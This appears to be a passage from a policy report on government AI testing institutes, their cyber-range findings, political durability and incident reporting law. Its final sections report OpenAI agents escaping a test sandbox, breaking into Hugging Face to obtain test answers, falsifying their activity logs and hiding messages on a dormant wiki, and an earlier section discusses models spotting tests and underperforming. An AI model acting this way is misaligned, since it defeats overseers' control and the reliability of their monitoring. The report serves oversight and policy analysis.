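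None of the three therefore has everything it needs. Britain has the strongest testing record but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The EU has that power but is still building its expertise. Most of the leading developers are in the US, which should help its testers get access, but the US spends the least where the figures can be compared.

### What the tests have told governments

The clearest findings concern cyberattacks. UK AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model succeeded in 6 of 10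 attempts on this range and 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

Less than eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no way in. Two OpenAI models still broke into it in every run they completed, and found routes the designers had not intended. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

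| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen before in its cyber ranges.

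Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model can reliably hack this network. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The result is weaker evidence about real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders might have caught an intruder well before the 15-hour mark.

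The trend in test results matters more to a government than any single score. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a cyber task models can complete by themselves. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

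At the February rate, abilities would have roughly doubled during the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model solves a range, a testing body can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, so it has to keep paying for new ranges. A government could easily leave this recurring cost out of its first budget.

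Testing also gives officials a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, models that anyone can download would match GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks between about March and June 2027, and no company could then restore safeguards that users had removed. This projection is based on only a few models, but a cybersecurity agency can plan around it.

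### Whether the tests change anything

The evidence that UK AISI influences companies' safeguards is first-hand but hard to check. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies did not identify the flaw or say what OpenAI changed.

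Safeguards have improved. UK AISI could bypass every system it tested, but the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests) rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, Computer Weekly reported. That is consistent with Davies's account, but also with companies having improved their safeguards for their own reasons. Britain's AI minister said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the government works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide use, but the improvement alone doesn't show that this work contributed to it.

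Connecting a government test to a release decision is harder still. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Mythos public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI published its findings six days later, so they can hardly explain the announcement, although they gave outsiders an independent check on it. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within days, rating its cyber capability "Critical". The institute said its results supported that rating, but this agreement doesn't show that the test changed OpenAI's decisions.

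The link to policy is better documented. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and they published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

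Burnham then set out four principles for international talks on AI, including independent checks on developers by experts who might work inside the companies. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he says that this intervention came from the institute, and he also credits conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He also mentions that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The change in position so far consists of principles rather than law, and UK AISI was plainly one cause of it, though nobody can say how large a cause.

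Test results also reach ordinary organisations through official advice. After the Mythos tests, the AI Security Institute urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep full logs, and pointed them to an NCSC scheme that helps with these measures. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. Evidence of how many organisations acted on this advice is missing.

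Better records would settle some of these questions with little extra work. For each serious flaw, a testing body could record when it told the company, what the company changed, and whether the same attack worked afterwards. It could publish the record once the details were no longer dangerous. Funders could make this a condition of their support.

### Access by consent, and results that bind nobody

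When testing is voluntary, companies can refuse to give government testers access to their models. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee pre-release access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. The US also relies on a voluntary pact, under which President Trump asked leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

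Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing when the model was announced, though no law required the company to provide it. The EU's cybersecurity agency was offered access only later. Companies that cooperate get expert testing and some public credibility. Testers who depend on goodwill may also hear more in informal conversation than an inspector would.

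However, the arrangement is most likely to break down when testing matters most, because a company that suspects its model will fail a test has the strongest reason to delay or limit it. Even cooperative companies withhold some information. UK AISI says it has privileged access to how developers build their models, but The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Governments can also change the terms. The NIST bulletin *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, the American centre housed at NIST, renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary.

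UK AISI also cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. The parliamentary committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. Giving UK AISI that power is one answer, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making it a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. A company might hide an embarrassing flaw from an agency that could fine it, even if it would have disclosed the flaw to a purely technical body.

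That is a good argument for separating the tester from the regulator, but not for having no regulator. A separate regulator could decide how to respond to UK AISI's findings. Some public bodies do both jobs, such as the US road safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. But it can buy a finished car from a dealer, whereas AI testers need an unreleased product and help from its maker. Until a law gives them that access, AI testers depend more than car testers do on companies being frank with them.

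### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model might recognise a test and behave better, or perform worse, than it would in real use, a problem that UK AISI studies. This casts much more doubt on failures than on successes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy 12 times, which shows that it has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. A model that fails may be unable to do the task, but it may also have lacked the right tools or held back.

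Officials should be more cautious about reassuring test results than alarming ones, because dangerous models may recognise a test and underperform. As an invented example, suppose one model in five has some dangerous ability, and a test catches 90% of those models and raises no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test, underperform and always pass, the test catches only 45% of the dangerous models, and a model that passes has about a 12% chance of being dangerous.

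Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, varying them, and watching how models behave after release. Access to a model's internal workings might also help. None of these measures removes the problem for a system capable enough to spot the remaining differences between tests and real use. A clean test result should carry less weight for loss of control than for cyberattacks, because loss of control depends partly on what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

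### Testers who have worked for the companies

Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People also move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made that were specific to Anthropic.

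Ties to industry can bias testers even without corruption. A tester who hopes to work for a company in two years may soften a criticism, and someone who has spent a career in the industry may share its view of which risks are normal. But few people outside the companies know how frontier models work, so a rule against hiring from them would make the body independent but leave it without the expertise to test well.

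Governments can limit conflicts of interest in other ways. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his Anthropic shares after joining. A testing body can also keep staff off evaluations of their former employers, make them wait before taking certain jobs, and have a second team repeat important tests. But each of these rules makes a job with modest pay less attractive.

Pressure can also come from politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

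### The case for compulsory testing

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release, and for the law to require it. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities, that their risks are less well understood, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. It wants this testing in addition to tests by the developer and qualified outside firms, with more scrutiny as the risk grows.

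Microsoft has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI because it builds AI models and sells cloud computing. A rule that covers only "frontier-defining" models would fall mainly on competitors if Microsoft's models were behind the frontier, and a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a new one. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices already emerging in the industry, which would give existing firms a head start in shaping the rules. Still, some of the paper's proposals would cost Microsoft money, such as stricter identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. Microsoft's interests don't make the paper's argument wrong, but legislators should get the details from another source.

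"Mandatory testing" can also mean several things. The EU's office can demand a model and test it, but that differs from requiring every frontier model to pass through a government test before release. A law could require the test but let the company decide whether to release the model, or it could forbid release until an official approves. Microsoft asks for a compulsory test whose results inform what may proceed and with what safeguards. It also wants legislation to establish graduated powers in advance, from demanding more information to limiting computing power.

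The delay from a single test looks manageable, although delay is the usual objection to testing. UK AISI's work on the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, using a range that already existed. Biological tests may take longer, and a small agency would have a backlog if several models were due for release in the same month. If a law requires tests before the agency has the staff to run them, the agency will have to hold up products or approve them without adequate testing. Such approval is worse than having no test if the public then believes the model is safe.

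Compulsory testing before release would also miss some of the risk. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could escape during that time, before it is tested. For this reason, the parliamentary committee treats the lack of controls on training and internal use as a separate gap. Most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, and a British law could do little about a foreign model that people can download.

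Even so, the case for a legal right of access is strong where a government already has capable testers. It would require little of honest companies beyond what they already do voluntarily, and it would also apply to companies that refuse access. A power to block releases is a bigger step, with more room for error and abuse. Britain could reasonably adopt a right of access before deciding whether to block releases, while the EU's greater need is for staff rather than new laws.

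### How to tell a working body from a nominal one

Dated results are better evidence that a public body is testing AI systems than a name, a director or a strategy document, especially when the body reports the number of attempts and admits its mistakes. UK AISI disclosed the setup error that had helped the models on Zero Energy, which a body concerned only with appearances might have left out. The institute also publishes often. Between 21 May and 18 June 2026, it released a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, a test of whether systems admit to being AI, and part of its research software.

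An outsider can look for some other signs:

- The body tests models before release and gives the dates.
- It replaces tests once models can solve them.
- Some of its findings are unwelcome to a company or a minister.
- Another agency uses the results and says so.
- Specialists fill the technical posts, and the body has a permanent head.

CAISSI does badly on several of these. It has stopped publishing its research, it has no permanent leader, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. A centre that tests models for national security may still be doing good work that it cannot publish. Legislators with the right clearance can find out by asking which models it has tested in the past six months, what it found, and who acted on the results.

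## Keeping that capacity through changes of government

A testing body takes years to build, and a new government can undo much of that work in weeks without formally closing the body. Ministers can leave the director's post empty, stop the reports or give the staff other tasks. The American centre has now operated under two presidents from opposing parties. It still tests frontier models, but its work is now much less useful to anyone outside the administration.

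### What happened to the American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. No statute established the institute, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of its agenda when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute still survived the transition with a new mission statement, MeriTalk reported, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Trump's AI Action Plan then assigned it to develop standards and evaluate frontier models. A House member welcomed that role at a hearing recorded in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

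The centre was less stable the next year. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST is now also acting director, according to ABC News. In the autumn the centre got its third name, based on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

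| Feature | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Kept, with a focus on national security |
| Agreements with developers | Kept on new terms, and extended to more companies |
| Staff | Partly kept, after some departures |
| Core funding | Roughly unchanged, at about $10 million a year |
| Permanent director | Lost |
| Published reports | Stopped |
| Distance from the White House | Much reduced |

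The features that survived are mostly ones the administration itself wanted, while those that disappeared mattered more to outsiders, such as members of Congress, allied governments and researchers who might check the methods. A warning from the centre can still reach the president, but if his advisers ignore it, few others will know it existed.

### Two readings of the White House link

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, as The Information first reported and Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Around the time of the April dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. The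 informal reporting that former officials described in November therefore looks like a further step in a process that began in the spring.

On the hopeful reading, the move gives the testers influence. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI. In an emergency, an official who works for Kratsios could get a finding to the president in hours. Powerful patrons may also help the centre get funding. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that testing models "does require resources" and that he wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported.

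The pessimistic reading is that the testers lose their independence. Trump has asked AI companies to police themselves, so a report that they are failing to do so would embarrass the people the testers now answer to. Even without an order, staff who need the goodwill of the president's advisers may soften a finding before anyone else sees it.

The timing does not clearly support either side. The reports had stopped by August, so the October plan cannot explain the silence, although Lutnick had invited the White House officials earlier. By June the administration had also asked Congress for a much larger budget, which suggests that the centre did not need to move in order to win support. A published report unwelcome to a large American developer, or an actual budget increase, would be better evidence.

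Whichever reading is right, the link ties the centre more closely to one president. A new president can reorganise White House staff almost at will, and will have little reason to trust advisers who served a rival. The link could therefore make the testers easier to discard after January 2029, even if it gives them more influence until then.

### How long government agencies last

Political scientists disagree about how often governments close agencies. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973, a closure rate of about a third of one per cent a year. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by 1997.

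The results differ partly because the studies chose agencies differently. Kaufman's organisations had already lasted until 1923, so his sample left out those that were abolished soon after they were created. Lewis counted agencies from their creation, so his result is the better guide for a body that is three years old.

Lewis also found that political turnover was a major cause of agency termination. An agency was more likely to be terminated once opponents of the people who had created it took power. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found a similar pattern in spending on federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that passed them.

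By these standards, January 2025 was a dangerous moment for the American centre, and getting through it was an achievement. But these studies mainly measure whether an organisation still exists, so they would count a centre as surviving even if it kept its offices and budget but stopped producing reports. To reduce extreme risk, the centre has to remain able to test a model and get an honest result to someone who can act on it.

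How durable the centre's testing work needs to be depends on when the danger comes. Suppose, for illustration, that each change of party in the White House has a 25% chance of wrecking that work. It then has a 75% chance of surviving one such change, but only a 42% chance of surviving three. If the most dangerous period is expected within five years, the main concern is the next presidential transition. A danger expected in the 2040s calls for much stronger protection, which should probably depend more on training people and recording methods than on preserving any particular office.

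### A statute

Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by writing it into law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would do this by amending the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and give the centre its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

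Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want debate over funding to delay the bill.

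The committee did agree on several new duties. According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, members agreed by voice vote that the centre should assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. They also added work on standards for AI agents and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. These duties are directly relevant to loss of control. A later administration could still neglect them, but Congress could hold it to account because they would be required by law.

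There is no sign of a floor vote since June. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses. Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. A bill with unanimous committee support has a fair chance of being reintroduced under new leadership, though the new majority may have different priorities for it.

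Other bills could carry the same provision. One by Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, opens with a section on the centre. In February, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced an AI standards bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), which went to the Commerce Committee. Having several bills makes it more likely that one passes, but it may also let legislators delay a decision while they wait for a better version.

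Even a statute gives an agency only limited protection. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to give its members technical advice. In 1995 a new majority ended its funding, and the office closed even though the law was not repealed. The executive can also dismantle an agency that Congress has recognised, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with USAID, the foreign aid agency, which had been in statute since 1998.

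A statute might not have protected the director whom the administration dismissed in April, either. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped the president from freely dismissing the head of a consumer finance agency. Congress has a stronger legal basis for regulating what the centre does. It could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date, or to send the full version to committees with security clearance. A breach would then be visible, whereas officials can stop publishing unnoticed when no law requires them to publish.

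### Money that lasts more than a year

An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money. A separate appropriations law has to provide it, normally every year. The existing provision is weak even for an authorisation. Public Knowledge (2025) published a coalition letter explaining that NIST "may use up to" $10 million a year for the institute, which sets a maximum but no minimum, so an unsympathetic director could spend less. The coalition also complained that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in 2024. Supporters have to make their case again each year, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a similar appeal for 2027.

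The administration's own request for 2027 was surprisingly generous to the centre. Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that it would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of leading Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

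The bill meant to secure the centre's future would therefore authorise $8 million a year less than the president had asked for. Appropriators sometimes provide more than the authorised amount, but opponents of an increase could cite the lower figure.

The parties also disagree about the larger bill that pays for the centre, though they agree that the centre should exist. *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May. The Senate committee has its own version, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies.

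Neither version was law in early December 2026. A stopgap act funded the government until 11 December, and such acts generally keep agencies near the previous year's spending. On 8 December, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed extending the deadline to 19 March 2027. It included full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department. If it passes, the centre will probably spend nearly half the financial year on its old budget, regardless of what the president requested.

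That delay makes it harder to recruit scarce engineers, because a manager who does not know whether next spring's budget will be $11 million or $28 million can hardly promise anyone a three-year post. Congress could provide money that stays available for several years, which would let the centre plan and keep working through a budget dispute. A hostile majority in a later Congress could take back unspent money, but it would have to pass a law to do so, which is harder than letting annual funding lapse.

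### Where the centre sits, and who else can do the work

Placing AI testing in a technical agency gives it some protection from political change. NIST develops measurements and standards for industries of all kinds, so AI testing there looks like ordinary scientific work. The protection is limited because the president appoints NIST's director, with Senate confirmation (House Science Committee, 2026). The agency also answers to the commerce secretary, who was able to bring in White House co-managers by inviting them himself.

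If several bodies can do the same work, it can continue when one of them loses its capacity. The Energy Department's laboratories and the intelligence agencies could do some of the same testing, and states can demand reports from developers under their own laws. The benefit depends on how independent the bodies are. If two testers each have a 30% chance of losing their capacity during a presidential term, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 9%, but it is close to 30% if one president's decision would end both.

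States are more independent than a second federal agency because the president does not control them. However, they rarely have the classified information or specialists needed for biological weapons tests. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would also weaken the protection states offer, because it would write the centre into law while overriding many state AI laws. A legally secure federal centre with no state counterparts could be worse than a fragile one with several.

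The Obernolte–Trahan bill would add another kind of backup. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors, whom the centre would certify and who would report to it. These auditors would keep some expertise outside the government, but the scheme would still depend on the centre. If a future president left the centre without a director or staff, there might be nobody to approve new auditors or read their reports.

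Institutes in allied countries are the backup least exposed to American politics. They can preserve test methods, train people and publish results when the US government does not. The British institute tested leading American models throughout 2026 while its American counterpart published little. But it relied on agreements with American companies, and a US administration could press those companies to stop giving it access. Allied institutes also cannot see American intelligence without permission or give orders to the operators of American data centres.

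### Support from both parties

Both countries dropped "safety" from the name of their testing body in 2025. In the US, supporters now present the work as a matter of security and national leadership. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the June bills as a step towards "securing America's leadership in artificial intelligence". This language helped Republicans back a body that a Democratic president had founded. OpenAI has also supported the centre, asking policymakers to give it more money.

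Describing the work in new terms risks changing it. The 2027 budget request lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models, which all fit easily under national security. It does not mention systems that might escape human control, although assessing AI progress could cover part of that. In June the House committee added a duty to track autonomous AI research, which suggests that both parties can accept such work when the proposal is concrete.

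Industry support also deserves some suspicion. Companies gain from a single federal tester that has no power over them, but they may be less supportive of one whose findings delay a release. The unanimous vote in June likewise came before members had decided how much the centre would cost or what it would do with a bad test result.

### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

The British institute has been disrupted less. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the election in July 2024. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit but left in place its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

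Andy Burnham's government has kept that capacity and added to it, with the extra £120 million, a wider role for Jade Leung and public support for its directors' advice.

The British institute and the American centre fared very differently, but neither has had a statute of its own, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference. It may be partly because British civil servants mostly stay in post when ministers change, whereas an American president fills thousands of posts. The British institute also had more money. By the time Labour took over, it had results that ministers could use, and a government has less reason to close a body it consults regularly.

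Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and Britain's changes of prime minister have tested its institute less than it may seem, because only one brought in a new party and Labour already favoured AI safety work. A prime minister who thought the institute was harming growth could merge it into another office without asking Parliament. Its usefulness to ministers who want it protects it well for now, but that protection would end under a government that did not want it.

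### When durability is a fault

Making a government body hard to abolish also makes it hard to correct. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States*, Lewis (2004) found that American agencies insulated from the president last longer than others, which leaves later presidents with organisations they cannot easily manage. A voter who elected a new government to change AI policy could reasonably object to that.

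Models can master a carefully built test within months, so a law that prescribes particular AI tests would soon have officials collecting meaningless results. A protected institute could also grow too close to the companies it evaluates, or keep reassuring the public on the basis of outdated methods.

Legislators can reduce the conflict by protecting the centre's functions in law and leaving its methods open. They could give it a right to test models before release, a duty to report to Congress and a minimum budget, but let it choose its own tests. An outside review every few years could recommend changes or closure. The House bill's authorisation runs out in 2032, which would give Congress an occasion to reconsider, although Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorisation has expired.

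How much protection a body should have also depends on its powers. If a tester that can only examine models and report its findings outlives its usefulness, the harm is limited, mostly to wasted money and false comfort. An office that can shut down data centres could do much more damage if nobody could remove its leaders or repeal its powers. This is a good reason to shield testers from political pressure but make emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

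## Detecting an AI emergency and raising the alarm

Testers and response teams can act on an emergency only after somebody notices it and reports it to them. In July 2026, the victim of an attack by AI agents detected the attack and told law enforcement before the agents' developer knew that its models were responsible. Californian officials then concluded that the state's reporting law had not required the developer to report the attack, and lawyers disagree about whether European law did.

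### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents built on the models (programs that work through many steps without a person directing each one) got out of that environment. Apparently without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

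Calcalist, drawing on Reuters, dates the escape to about 9 July and the intrusion to 11–13 July. The later dates come mostly from the two companies' public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | OpenAI |
| About 9 July | Agents leave the test environment | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
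| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account, having already told law enforcement | Law enforcement and the public, but not whose agents they were |
| About 20 July | The two companies first discuss the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI's delay in noticing is more worrying. Paganini (2026), summarising the Reuters investigation, says the agent operated for more than a week before OpenAI realised what had happened. By then the FBI had been told and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

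OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did but much less about why people at the company did not stop them sooner.

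### Who has to tell whom

A developer usually has the best chance of seeing trouble first because it holds the logs. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use the term "detection asymmetry" for the problem that, before harm occurs, developers hold nearly all the evidence but have the least incentive to report it. They see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory. The Hugging Face case complicates this, because a duty to report achieves nothing until the developer notices the problem.

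Better monitoring would help, but monitoring is getting harder. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that reading models' written reasoning offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one record is much easier than finding one among millions in time to raise the alarm. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

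An employee may notice a problem that monitoring missed or that managers would rather not disclose. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers, and the EU has opened a confidential reporting channel for technology workers, according to Fortune (2026). Neither arrangement sets a deadline, because reporting is voluntary. California also accepts reports from anyone through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An engineer can use the portal on a weekend, but staff may not read the report until Monday.

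Victims and outside researchers have no duty to report under the AI laws compared below. Hugging Face went to law enforcement because somebody had broken into its systems. In a separate case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had detected this.

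Intelligence agencies matter most when a hostile state is involved. Gomez and colleagues studied a cluster of Russian influence operations that used AI. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had pieced the pattern together, and even complete data sharing between AI developers would not have revealed it. There is no public deadline for an agency to pass such a finding to the officials responsible for AI, so a government has to set one in its own procedures.

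The agency that receives a report may be unable to act on it. Californian reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which has few specialists in frontier models, while most of the relevant expertise and intelligence is in Washington. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing what companies report about their internal use of models. Britain has capable testers, but no law requires developers to disclose incidents to them. The EU has the most direct route in principle, because its AI Office both receives reports on general-purpose models and has the power to respond.

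### What the laws require

Reporting mandates for general-purpose AI are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted them by July 2025. California adopted one that September, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants, and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

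| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | EU, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Certain events that cause injury, death or catastrophe, and some deception of the developer by a model | The same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Serious incidents", with some doubt about how severe they must be |
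| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | 72 hours | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives it | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement if the threat is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office |
| What can follow | Reports to the governor and legislature; penalties sought by the attorney general | Public reporting; penalties sought by the attorney general | Investigation and corrective measures | Demands for information, model testing, corrective measures, restriction or recall, fines |

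New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but a shorter deadline doesn't help with events that neither law covers. Arnold and Llerena found that New York, California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. If someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the event counts only if it leads to death or injury. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

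The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It applies only if the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might meet the first conditions but would probably not meet the last, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also object that a developer has to know whether an incident reveals a greater risk before it must report, although finding that out is a main purpose of reporting.

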